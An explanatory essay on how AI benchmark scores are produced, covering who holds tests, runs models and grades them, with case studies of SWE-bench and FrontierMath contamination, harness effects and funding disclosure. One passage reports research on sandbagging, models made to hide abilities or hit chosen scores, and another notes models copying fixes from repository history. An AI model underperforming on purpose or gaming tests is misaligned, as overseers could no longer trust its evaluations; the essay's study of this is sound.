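# Who runs, who grades and who holds the test set in AI evaluation

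## Who holds the test, who runs the model and who scores the answers

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. In most evaluations, much as in a school exam, somebody writes questions or tasks, the model produces answers, and somebody counts how many are right. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) trace scores from public rankings to the customers who pick a model and the investors who fund its maker, and then to regulators. Developers, the companies that train the models, also use test results to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

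Producing any such result involves three jobs. Someone holds the test set, which is the questions plus the answers or checks that go with them, and so controls who sees it. Someone runs a particular version of the model on the questions, with particular settings, tools and budget. Someone scores the answers, which means deciding what counts as correct. One company can do all three jobs or several organisations can share them, and a reader who sees only "68 per cent" can't tell which happened.

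### Four ways to divide the jobs

Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, under ordinary conditions, on an invented test of 100 chemistry questions. A fair score is about 60, though luck alone typically moves a score on 100 questions by about five points in either direction. Four arrangements for holding the test, running the model and scoring the answers cover most of what happens in practice. In the table, the benchmark creator is whoever writes and maintains the test set.

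| Arrangement | Holds the test set | Runs the model | Scores the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer does everything | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Creator keeps the answers | Benchmark creator | Developer | Benchmark creator |
| Creator does everything | Benchmark creator | Benchmark creator, through the developer's servers | Benchmark creator |
| Outside evaluator brings a test | Outside evaluator | Outside evaluator, with access that the developer grants | Outside evaluator |

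A developer that holds the test, runs the model and scores the answers can make every kind of error. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence, described this arrangement as standard practice, saying that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). The best-known error is contamination, in which test material gets into the training data and the score partly measures memory. Suppose 20 of the 100 questions, with their answers, are in the training data and the model memorises them. It now gets all 20 right instead of the expected 12, and its score rises from 60 to 68 with no gain in chemistry. This can happen without bad intent, because developers train on huge quantities of text that can easily include a public test.

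Lenient marking is harder to spot. If ten of the answers are half right, a generous marker and a strict one can differ by ten points on the same set of outputs. The marker is often a language model working from a list of criteria. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of ten governments and the bodies that test AI for them), tells evaluators to compare such a marker's verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample. A developer could let outsiders re-mark everything by publishing the questions and outputs, but the next model may then train on those questions.

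The creator can instead publish the questions and keep the answers. The developer runs its model and sends in a file of responses, and the creator marks it. The developer can no longer train on the answer key or mark generously, though its staff could still work out answers to the questions and train on those. The developer also still controls the settings. A model is tested inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts and tools and sets limits on time and retries. The developer chooses the harness, how long the model may reason, and how many attempts count. Even without changing any of these, it could run the invented test ten times and report the best score without lying. If chance on each question is independent from run to run, that score will typically be around 67 or 68.

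The usual remedy is to try out settings on one set of questions and report the score on another. The International Network suggests using a handful of questions for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. It lists tuning on the reported questions among the most common and consequential mistakes. Splitting the questions leaves fewer for the final score, and a score from 25 questions varies by about ten points by chance, twice as much as a score from 100. Who holds a test can also be less clear than the table suggests. For example, one developer, OpenAI, paid for and mostly owns the mathematics test FrontierMath.

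In the third arrangement the creator keeps the questions too. It sends them to the model over the internet, collects the replies and marks them. The developer has no say in the harness or the marking. But every question still passes through the developer's servers, where only a promise or a contract prevents someone from saving a copy. The developer also controls which system answers. The International Network warns that different providers can serve nominally the same model with materially different capabilities, and asks evaluators to record which provider they used.

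The more common problem here is weak elicitation. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, such as by rewording prompts, adding tools or allowing more reasoning. A creator who tests thirty models on a small budget may use one prompt for all of them, and a model that handles that prompt badly might score 50 on the invented test when it could have scored 60 with a better one.

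The people who create a test can also have a conflict of interest, which is any financial, professional or personal stake that could bias an evaluator's choices. *IBIB* (2026), which ranks eleven companies' AI systems on a private test, is unusually frank about its own. All its authors work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses and competes with several of the ranked vendors, and no vendor had a chance to reply before publication. The paper discloses all this and lists as a further problem that outsiders cannot falsify results from private questions, although privacy does keep the answers out of training data.

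There is some abstract evidence that keeping tests secret has other side effects. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six developers, an evaluator and 51 groups of customers, then switched the tests from public to private. The gap between a model's score and how well it served customers shrank on most tests but grew on a few, depending on which skills the hidden questions rewarded. They present the results as a source of hypotheses, which seems right because they set the simulated customers' needs by hand.

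In the last arrangement, which looks the cleanest of the four, an independent evaluator, meaning a body outside the developer, brings its own test. An evaluator who wants to test a model before its release still needs the developer's permission. The terms of that permission cover which version is tested, for how many days, with the safety filters on or off, and what the evaluator may publish. METR, a research group that has tested unreleased models under confidentiality agreements, works under terms of this sort. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) attributes control of the terms to the frontier companies, whether they invite the evaluator in or the evaluator works from outside. Too few days of access again leads to weak elicitation. Control over publication also makes selective publication possible. If a developer commissions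 four outside tests and only the two with flattering results are published, both reports can be accurate and still give a wrong overall picture of the model.

Money can also influence evaluators, even without a contract clause. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that an evaluator who depends on repeat business from AI companies has a reason to keep them happy.

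Writing the test questions gives an outside body less power over an evaluation than one might expect. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 joint exercise by several governments' AI institutes, led by Singapore and Britain. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili, and are listed as co-authors of the exercise's report, but there is no record of Kenya running a model. The paper also examines twelve African evaluation projects and finds that groups who designed a test without controlling the computing, funding or model access behind it never reached more than partial independence.

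### Which way the bias runs

Contamination, reporting the best of ten runs and lenient marking all raise a score, which is what a developer would like for a launch announcement. But if the 100 questions were about making chemical weapons, and the developer's policy was to hold back any model that scored above 30, the developer would gain from a low score. This is close to real practice. Dave and colleagues note that leading developers have tied release decisions to capability thresholds that they set and measure internally.

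A tester can easily get a low score through the way the test is run. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each weapons question. With one attempt per question, its expected score is 10 per cent, well under the line. With five independent attempts per question, counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeds, the expected score is 41 per cent, because the chance of failing all five is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent. Both scores are accurate, and which one matters depends on whether a would-be poisoner could try five times and tell which attempt worked. A tester might also leave the safety filters on and count refusals as failures, which could be fair for a public chatbot but is a poor guide to what someone could do after getting round the filters.

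A model can also underperform because someone has made it do so. Thurnherr and colleagues cite research on "sandbagging", in which experimenters prompted or trained language models to hide particular abilities or to hit a chosen score. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has begun to address the problem. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires signatory companies to use elicitation at least as good as the state of the art, and to match what a likely misuser could manage.

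A protection that suits one purpose may be nearly useless for another. A held-out set, meaning questions or answers that the developer never sees, is a good defence against an inflated chemistry score but does almost nothing about a weapons score that is low because nobody tried very hard. To judge the weapons score, a reader needs to know the number of attempts, the tools, the state of the filters and how much time the testers had.

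### Neutral test holders before 2020

Entrusting the test to an organisation that isn't competing is an old idea. In the mid-1980s, American agencies had grown wary of AI research, which often promised more than it could deliver. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the defence research agency DARPA, proposed stricter testing to get speech recognition funded again. He enlisted the government's standards laboratory, now called NIST, to prepare shared recordings. The textbook chapter *Datasets* tells this story and quotes the researcher Kenneth Ward Church, who called the result "glamour-and-deceit-proof".

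Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* describes the rounds of 1987 and 1988, in which the laboratory (then the National Bureau of Standards) chose the recordings and the research groups ran their own systems on them. Differences in how the systems wrote words complicated the scoring. One group's system could output "CITRUS-1" for one pronunciation of "citrus", and another's wrote San Diego as two words where the official word list had one. Each group also had its own scoring software, so the Bureau combined the best features into a single program and distributed it. Before the June 1988 round, researchers noticed that 8 of the 12 test speakers also appeared in another part of the collection. They agreed on a standard training set of 72 speakers that excluded those eight, to guard against what is now called contamination. The Bureau held some recordings back for later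 years, but it sent the current test material to the groups along with the scoring program, so the results depended a good deal on the groups' honesty.

In NIST's text-search contest, TREC, groups could not train on the answers because the answers did not exist until after the systems had run. In the first round, in 1992, 25 groups received about two gigabytes of documents and a list of topics, and sent back the documents their systems found. Harman's *Overview of TREC-1* explains that the organisers then pooled the top 100 documents from each system for each topic, and a human assessor judged which were relevant. TREC also let companies take part for evaluation only, so they could keep their algorithms secret.

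In both programmes the competitors ran their own systems. Donoho's *50 Years of Data Science* describes a stricter version in which the referee also runs the systems. He calls it the "Common Task Framework", a term he takes from the linguist Mark Liberman. Competitors train on public data and submit their prediction rule to the referee, who runs it on data they cannot see.

Each score a referee reports before the final result reveals a little about the hidden answers. The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings that ran from 2006 to 2009 and drew 44,014 submissions, dealt with this by splitting its secret ratings in two. According to *Datasets*, half determined the running leaderboard and the other half determined the winner, so tuning to the leaderboard gave a team no advantage in the final result.

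The ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in recognising objects in photographs, instead limited teams to two submissions a week to its test server. In June 2015 ImageNet (2015) announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between late November and mid-May, when the rule allowed about 48. More than 40 of those submissions came within five days in March. Nobody had stolen the answers, but a team that tries many near-identical versions can keep whichever one happens to score best, and can also use the test results to guide its next round of research. The organisers called the first advantage small but potentially significant.

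The leading results were so close that even a small gain from extra submissions could matter. Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58 per cent, against 4.8 for Google and 4.94 for Microsoft (The Register, 2015). The organisers did not estimate how much of that lead came from the extra submissions. They said that Baidu's results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked it not to take part for 12 months. The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised for a "mistake". Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that Baidu then held an internal inquiry and dismissed him. Wu later told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the charge of cheating was baseless.

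A test set can remain useful even after heavy use. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a small public set of images, and *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* notes that when researchers checked, the ranking of popular models had largely held up. A ranking can be right even if every score in it is slightly too high, but when two companies are only a fifth of a percentage point apart, the ranking is in doubt too.

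NIST returned to the strict version of the idea in July 2026, when it launched a programme in which developers hand over their models and NIST runs them on data it keeps sealed. It describes itself as a neutral third party. In its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), NIST expects the programme to include hundreds of tests eventually. The programme launched with three tests and results from one model.

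## SWE-bench Verified: a public test that developers run themselves

SWE-bench measures how well AI models fix bugs in real software. After 2024, scores on its best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard part of model launches. The benchmark doesn't exactly fit any of the four arrangements above, because anyone can download both the tasks and the answers. The developer usually runs its own model, and a program checks which attempts pass.

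### What a model has to do

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* at Princeton and the University of Chicago from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. They began with about 90,000 proposed changes. They kept a change only if the project had accepted it, it resolved a reported issue, and it came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed afterwards. That left 2,294 tasks.

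One of the tasks comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Somebody had reported that Django's login code queried the database even when there was no username to look up. The model gets this report and a copy of Django's code from just before the fix, and has to produce a patch, which is a file of lines to add and remove. The human fix added two lines that stop the login function early if the username or password is missing.

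The scoring program then applies the model's patch and runs two groups of unit tests, which are short programs that each check one piece of behaviour. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch fixes the fault. Tests in the second group passed before and after the human fix, so they check whether the patch breaks anything else. The patch must pass every test in both groups. The model doesn't have access to the tests while it works, but they have been on the internet for years, along with the human fix.

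The best early model, Claude 2, solved 1.96 per cent of the tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explained that some of the failures were the fault of the tests. In one task, the unit test required a warning message whose exact wording appeared nowhere in the issue. OpenAI was using SWE-bench to judge how far its models could act on their own, which it treats as a safety risk. Unfair tests made the models look less capable than they were.

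OpenAI therefore had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three people on each, and dropped any task in which at least one of them found a serious problem. This removed 68.3 per cent of the tasks. OpenAI and the original authors then released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-benchVerified. GPT-4o, OpenAI's model, had a best score of 16 per cent on the old test and 33.2 per cent on the new one. The new set had fewer hard tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the screening had probably removed unfair tasks and not just hard ones. OpenAI had helped to repair a test on which it also competed, but it published the tasks and all of its reviewers' judgements for others to check.

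### One model, several scores

Anyone can run SWE-bench and publish the result without permission. The tester chooses the harness, the reasoning budget and the number of attempts, and each can change the score a lot. OpenAI gave an extreme example in its 2024 announcement, using Lite, a 300-task version of the test. GPT-4 solved 2.7 per cent of the tasks in an early harness that looked up relevant files for it, and 28.3 per cent in a later harness called CodeR.

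The gap has narrowed since then, but it can still reverse a ranking. The clearest case comes from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, built by the data company Scale AI. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at the highest reasoning setting. The paper compares two harnesses: Terminus-2, which gives the model a bare command line, and Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

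| Model | CAIS with Terminus-2 | CAIS with Codex | OpenAI's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

The full model's three scores correspond to about 369, 400 and 422 tasks solved out of 731. The difference between the first two could be partly due to chance, since Scale gives similar scores a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. The smaller models gained 12 and 15 points from Codex, which is too much to be explained by chance. Nano, the smallest of the three models, scored higher in Codex than the full model did in Terminus-2.

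Now add a competitor. Anthropic reported 53.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, so on the two developers' own figures GPT-5.4 wins by 4.3 points. In Terminus-2, Claude scored 56.7 and wins by 6.2. Scale ran both models in a third harness, mini-swe-agent, and according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* GPT-5.4 won again, by 59.1 to 51.9. None of this requires anybody to have cheated. Using one harness for every model doesn't settle which is better, and a company that is going to use Codex anyway should probably look at the Codex score. (A similar gap between a developer's figure and an outsider's appeared in mathematics, with OpenAI's o3.)

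Budgets matter at least as much. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test, gives two scores for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. With a limit of 50 turns and two dollars per task, GPT-5 solved 25.9 per cent. Scale AI acknowledged in a notice about reproducing the paper that these limits held models back, and said it was rerunning the models with up to 250 turns and no cost limit. GPT-5 scored 41.8 per cent in the later results.

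This also affects claims about progress. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, describes a rise on Pro from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. But the 23.3 was GPT-5's score at medium reasoning under the two-dollar limit. Measured from 41.8, the rise is about 39 points instead of 57. That is still very fast, but nearly a third of the headline increase may have come from a bigger budget and a higher reasoning setting.

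"Number of attempts" can mean how many trials were averaged or how many patches a system wrote for each task before submitting one. According to a summary by the agency Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic averaged five trials for the scores in its June 2026 system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Averaging makes a score steadier but not higher. Other systems write several patches for each task and submit the one that looks best, which does raise the score if they choose well. The main Verified leaderboard, run by the SWE-bench team, mixes these systems with simple ones. The team also offers a view called Bash Only, in which every model uses the same plain harness. It marks the runs that it performed or checked itself.

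Testers also don't always use all 500 tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the research group runs only the 484 it could validate on its own computers. A model that solves 387 of those scores 80 per cent. On the full set it could score from 77.4 to 80.6 per cent, depending on how many of the other 16 it solves. The difference is small, but launch announcements have emphasised smaller leads.

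### Why OpenAI gave up on Verified

In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) attributed this to the test. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4 per cent).

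In 49 of the 82, the unit tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For one task, from the code-checking tool pylint, only a patch that created a function named "get_annotation" could pass, and the issue never mentioned that name. In another 26, the unit tests checked for features that the description left out. One task from the mathematics library SymPy described one fault, but its tests covered three. The last seven had assorted problems.

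The 59.4 per cent is a share of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 per cent of the full 500. OpenAI picked the batch because a model struggled with it, so the other 362 tasks probably have fewer faults of this kind. They could have the opposite fault, tests so loose that a bad patch passes, which an audit of failures would mostly miss. Epoch AI had earlier put the share of flawed tasks at 5 to 10 per cent, partly because three people had already reviewed each one. OpenAI's audit used six reviewers per task, who evidently found faults that the earlier three had missed.

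OpenAI's other complaint was contamination. It used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns, to see what they remembered about each task. GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and reproduced the two added lines when given the ID of the Django login task and half the issue's title. Claude quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word. Gemini recited the description and the fix from a task's ID alone.

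GPT-5 was given the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used a second model to check for leaks and then read the strongest cases by hand. The published examples, one for each model, are convincing, but they don't show how many of the 500 tasks a model has memorized or how many points that adds to its score.

Developers would find this kind of contamination hard to avoid. A model can learn the Django fix without training on SWE-bench, because every later version of Django contains it. In another Django task, the unit tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the issue didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it after recalling, in its written reasoning, roughly which version of Django had introduced the setting. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible.

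Later scores make this more puzzling. A table compiled by R&D World (2026) from developers' own documents gives Claude Fable 5, released that June, 95 per cent on Verified. With only 25 failures, the model must have passed at least 57 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had found faulty. We can't tell from the score how it did so. It may have remembered the fixes, or it may have guessed from the surrounding code what the project's maintainers would want, which is a real skill in a programmer. The engineers may also have been too quick to call a task impossible.

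### Keeping some of the tasks private

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Scale, which built it, tried to prevent contamination in two ways. For the public tasks, it chose projects with "copyleft" licences, which can oblige anyone who reuses the code to share their own, in the hope that companies would leave such code out of their training data. It also kept more than half of the 1,865 tasks private. Of the private tasks, 276 use code that Scale bought from 18 start-ups, and Scale publishes only the scores for these. The other 858 form a held-out set similar to the public one, so that Scale can check later whether models have become suspiciously good at the public tasks.

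Under the tight budget limits, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7 per cent of the public tasks and 17.8 per cent of the start-up tasks, while GPT-5 solved 25.9 and 15.7 per cent. Scale interprets the lower scores on the start-up tasks as a sign that private code gives a more realistic measure, but the start-ups' code might just be harder to work with. The held-out set would better separate the two explanations, because its tasks come from the same kind of project as the public ones. However, Scale has said it won't put those results on its public leaderboards.

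For the start-up tasks, Scale holds the test set, runs the models and does the scoring, so its own interests matter. It sells training data to AI developers, and in June 2025 Meta took a 49 per cent stake in it. A Meta model, Muse Spark 1.1, leads Scale's ranking on the public tasks with 61.5 per cent, against 59.1 for GPT-5.4, but the lead is within the margin of error and the list has no Claude model newer than Opus 4.6. Anyone with access to the models can rerun the public tasks, but nobody outside Scale can rerun the private ones.

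OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro after less than five months. An automatic filter had picked out 286 suspicious public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 broken. Human engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI concluded that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that in one task the description called for a single space but the hidden test expected two. For 9.4 per cent of all the tasks, the engineers' most common choice of main problem was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass. Broken tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, and the net effect on any given model is unclear.

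OpenAI had something to gain here, because a month earlier Anthropic had reported 80 per cent on Pro for Fable 5, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6. But the tasks are public, and others had already found fault with them. A post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes a full audit that found 15 to 24 per cent of tasks unsolvable. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro in mid-June because some models were copying the fix from the project's stored history.

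### Scores in late 2026

Developers did not all stop at once. Anthropic reported both Verified and Pro in June 2026, while OpenAI reported only Pro for GPT-5.5. Digital Applied notes that Anthropic took competitors' figures from their own documents and did not rerun their models, so Anthropic's comparison table mixes harnesses in the same way that reversed the ranking of GPT-5.4 and Claude. In August, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) still reported Pro, using a version of the test environment that the model's developers had altered to hide the old fixes.

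Outsiders have had mixed success in reproducing these scores. CAIS, using OpenAI's harness, came within four points of OpenAI's figure for each of the three sizes of GPT-5.4. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 in Codex 31 points on Pro, while OpenAI reported 58.6 per cent. A gap that large suggests that the two used different settings or scoring.

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* no longer includes any version of SWE-bench. One of the index's three parts is an adaptation of FrontierCode, a test from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Experienced open-source maintainers wrote FrontierCode's marking criteria, which cover the design of the code as well as whether it works. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 45.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra second with 42.8. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding agents that compete with Devin, so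 Cognition, too, has a commercial interest in the results.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) goes further towards privacy by taking all its tasks from company code that Specific Labs licensed. Fable 5.1 came first in September with 38.8 per cent. There are only ten tasks, and the 640 scored runs work out at eight per task for each of the eight combinations of model and harness. Repeating each task reduces the effect of chance in any single run, but each task still counts for ten percentage points of the score.

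## FrontierMath: a test paid for and mostly owned by one developer

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps almost entirely off the internet to prevent contamination. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the first problems. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Tier 4 is research-level, and a single problem can take an expert weeks to solve.

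A program marks the answers. The model reads a problem, works on it with a tool that runs Python code, and submits a short piece of code that returns the answer, often a whole number. A correct answer earns one point, whatever the reasoning behind it. This leaves little room for lenient marking, but a model can earn the point in a way the problem's author didn't intend. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

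Epoch created FrontierMath, keeps the problems, runs models on them and publishes the scores. But OpenAI paid for the test, owns most of it and has a copy of most of the answers, so it can also run the test in-house.

### How the funding became public

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders and reached a deal with OpenAI, as Epoch explained in January 2025 in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Under the deal, Epoch could not publicly name OpenAI without its permission. Epoch asked for permission before launching FrontierMath in November 2024 but had not received it by then, so the announcement did not name OpenAI as the funder.

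Permission came by 20 December, when OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI said o3 had solved 25.2 per cent of FrontierMath, when no earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch disclosed the connection in a footnote to the fifth version of its paper, thanking OpenAI for its "support". The footnote didn't mention that OpenAI had access to the problems.

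Many of the mathematicians who wrote those problems learned of OpenAI's role only afterwards. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and according to a forum post that The Decoder summarises, most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work. Some might have refused to write questions for an AI company, or asked for more money.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the group should have pushed harder for the right to be open, particularly with the mathematicians. The contract prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly, but Epoch says it was allowed to tell contributors that an AI company was involved. The contract therefore doesn't explain why so many of them didn't know.

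### What OpenAI got for its money

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns all of them. It received the statements and solutions, except for 50 problems for which Epoch would provide only the statements. Epoch can test any company's model on the problems and publish the result, even an embarrassing one, without asking OpenAI. But it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else. OpenAI could also keep its involvement undisclosed, and for a while it did.

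OpenAI also promised verbally not to train its models on the problems, but outsiders can't check whether it has kept that promise. OpenAI could keep it and still use scores on the problems to guide its research, as Baidu's team could with its extra ImageNet submissions. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said at the time that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3. Rival developers didn't have the problems, so they could not have used them this way.

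The 50 withheld solutions were supposed to provide an independent check, but they were not ready when OpenAI announced o3. Besiroglu initially spoke as if the held-out set existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's figure but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test.

In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Romer called the held-out set an illusion because OpenAI has the problem statements and could pay mathematicians to solve them. This seems right about deliberate cheating. But withholding only the solutions still protects against carelessness, such as a file of answers ending up in a training set by mistake, which is probably the more likely danger.

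Epoch got better terms for Tier 4, which it completed in mid-2025. It gave OpenAI 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and withheld the other 20 problems and their solutions. Those 20 still pass through OpenAI's computers whenever Epoch tests an OpenAI model. Epoch has avoided sending problems to a model's developer where it could. It tested DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, through the hosting company Fireworks for data security, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

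Romer also predicted, wrongly, that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. Epoch tested o3 in April 2025, once the public could use it, and published a score far below OpenAI's.

### Why o3 scored 25 per cent and then 10

Epoch's score for the released o3 was about 10 per cent. OpenAI's December results had included a matching lower figure, according to a TechCrunch article reprinted by BusinessGhana, but the 25 per cent figure had made the headlines. Epoch's and OpenAI's tests differed in the problems, the model, the amount of computing and the harness.

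OpenAI used the 180 problems that existed in November 2024, and Epoch used 290 from the completed set of February 2025. The newer problems could have been harder, but there is a limit to how much of the difference in scores this can explain. A quarter of 180 is 45 problems. If all 45 were still in the larger set and o3 had failed every new problem, it would have scored about 16 per cent. If ten of the 45 had moved to the small sample that Epoch made public, it would still have scored 12 per cent.

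The model had changed too. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different benchmark, found that the released o3 did significantly worse on its reasoning tests than the December version. According to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, OpenAI's Wenda Zhou explained that the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use.

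OpenAI's Mark Chen had said in December that the high score came from "aggressive test-time compute", which means letting the model do far more computing on each problem. Epoch allowed much less. In November 2025 it raised its limit tenfold, to a million tokens per problem (a token is a piece of text, usually shorter than a word), because models kept running out. This implies a limit of about 100,000 tokens when Epoch tested o3, so Epoch's 10 per cent may have understated what the released model could do.

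OpenAI may also have had a better harness, as Epoch AI itself suggested, but OpenAI didn't publish enough detail to show how much this added. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post, notes that OpenAI reported 32 per cent for the smaller o3-mini with a Python tool, while Epoch got 11 per cent. Customers could use o3-mini from the start, so a weaker released version is a less plausible explanation for that gap. Computing power and the harness could well have produced most of it.

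The simplest reading is that o3's 25 per cent was a real score from a set-up that no customer could buy. The gap between that score and Epoch's result is poor evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers. A model can recall a memorised answer with little compute and in any harness, so if o3 had learned the solutions, it should have done well in Epoch's test too.

### Problems OpenAI had seen and problems it hadn't

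A more direct way to look for contamination is to compare OpenAI's models' scores on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has with their scores on the ones Epoch withheld. Epoch has published this comparison for several models. The GPT-5.2 Pro figures come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and all the figures predate the June 2026 corrections.

| Private problems | What OpenAI had | GPT-5.2 Pro solved | GPT-5.4 Pro solved |
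|---|---|---|---|
| 237 in Tiers 1–3 | Statements and solutions | – | 52% |
| 53 in Tiers 1–3 | Statements only | – | 42% |
| 28 in Tier 4 | Statements and solutions | 5 (18%) | 7 (25%) |
| 20 in Tier 4 | Neither | 10 (50%) | 11 (55%) |

In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the others, as would be expected with contamination. In Tier 4, it scored 30 points lower on them. Epoch AI says neither difference is statistically significant, so chance is a plausible explanation for both.

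GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52 per cent on the 237 problems, so it had not memorised all the solutions, which would have put its score close to 100. But the lack of a significant difference between the two groups does not rule out contamination on a smaller scale. With groups of 237 and 53 problems, luck alone typically produces a gap of seven or eight points, and a gap has to reach about 15 before the usual statistical test detects it. If GPT-5.4 Pro had memorised 24 solutions to problems it would otherwise have failed, its score on the 237 would have risen by ten points, and the test would probably have missed it.

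The two groups of Tier 4 problems are so small that only a gap of about 30 percentage points or more would be unlikely to arise by chance. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 32 points higher on the problems OpenAI had never been given. If the two groups had been equally hard for it, a gap at least that large in either direction would have occurred only about 3 per cent of the time. The earlier GPT-5 Pro also did better on the withheld problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, it solved eight problems over two runs, five of them from the 20 that Epoch had withheld.

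Epoch fairly concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro's result showed no evidence of over-fitting. Apart from luck, the most likely explanation for the higher score on the withheld problems is that they are easier, since a model wouldn't be expected to do better on problems because its developer hadn't seen them. That difference in difficulty could hide some contamination. Suppose that, without contamination, GPT-5.4 Pro would solve 55 per cent of the withheld problems and 15 per cent of the others. Its 25 per cent on the others would then include ten points from memory, and the table would look the same.

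One could test this with a rival's model. Anthropic and Google don't have the solutions to either group of problems, so if their models also did 30 points better on the withheld problems, that would mean those problems are easier. Epoch's posts about these runs report the two groups separately only for OpenAI's models, though one post also gives scores for models from Google and xAI.

### Errors in 147 of the 350 problems

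In May 2026 Epoch put a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the test's main page, saying that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count was higher after people checked the flags. On 12 June Epoch released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147 of the original 350, or 42 per cent. Tier 4 lost seven of its 50 problems and Tiers 1 to 3 lost five of 300.

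Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. A single missing condition can change a problem's answer, so a model that correctly solves the problem as written can be marked wrong. Scores rose for all models on the new version, but their ranking stayed much the same.

The old scores were therefore fairly good for comparing models but poor for judging their mathematical ability. If every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 57 per cent on the original Tiers 1 to 3 and 62 per cent on Tier 4. The true ceilings were probably higher, because a model can sometimes guess what a problem's author meant. Even so, GPT-5.4 Pro's 50 per cent on Tiers 1 to 3 was closer to the highest achievable score than it appeared.

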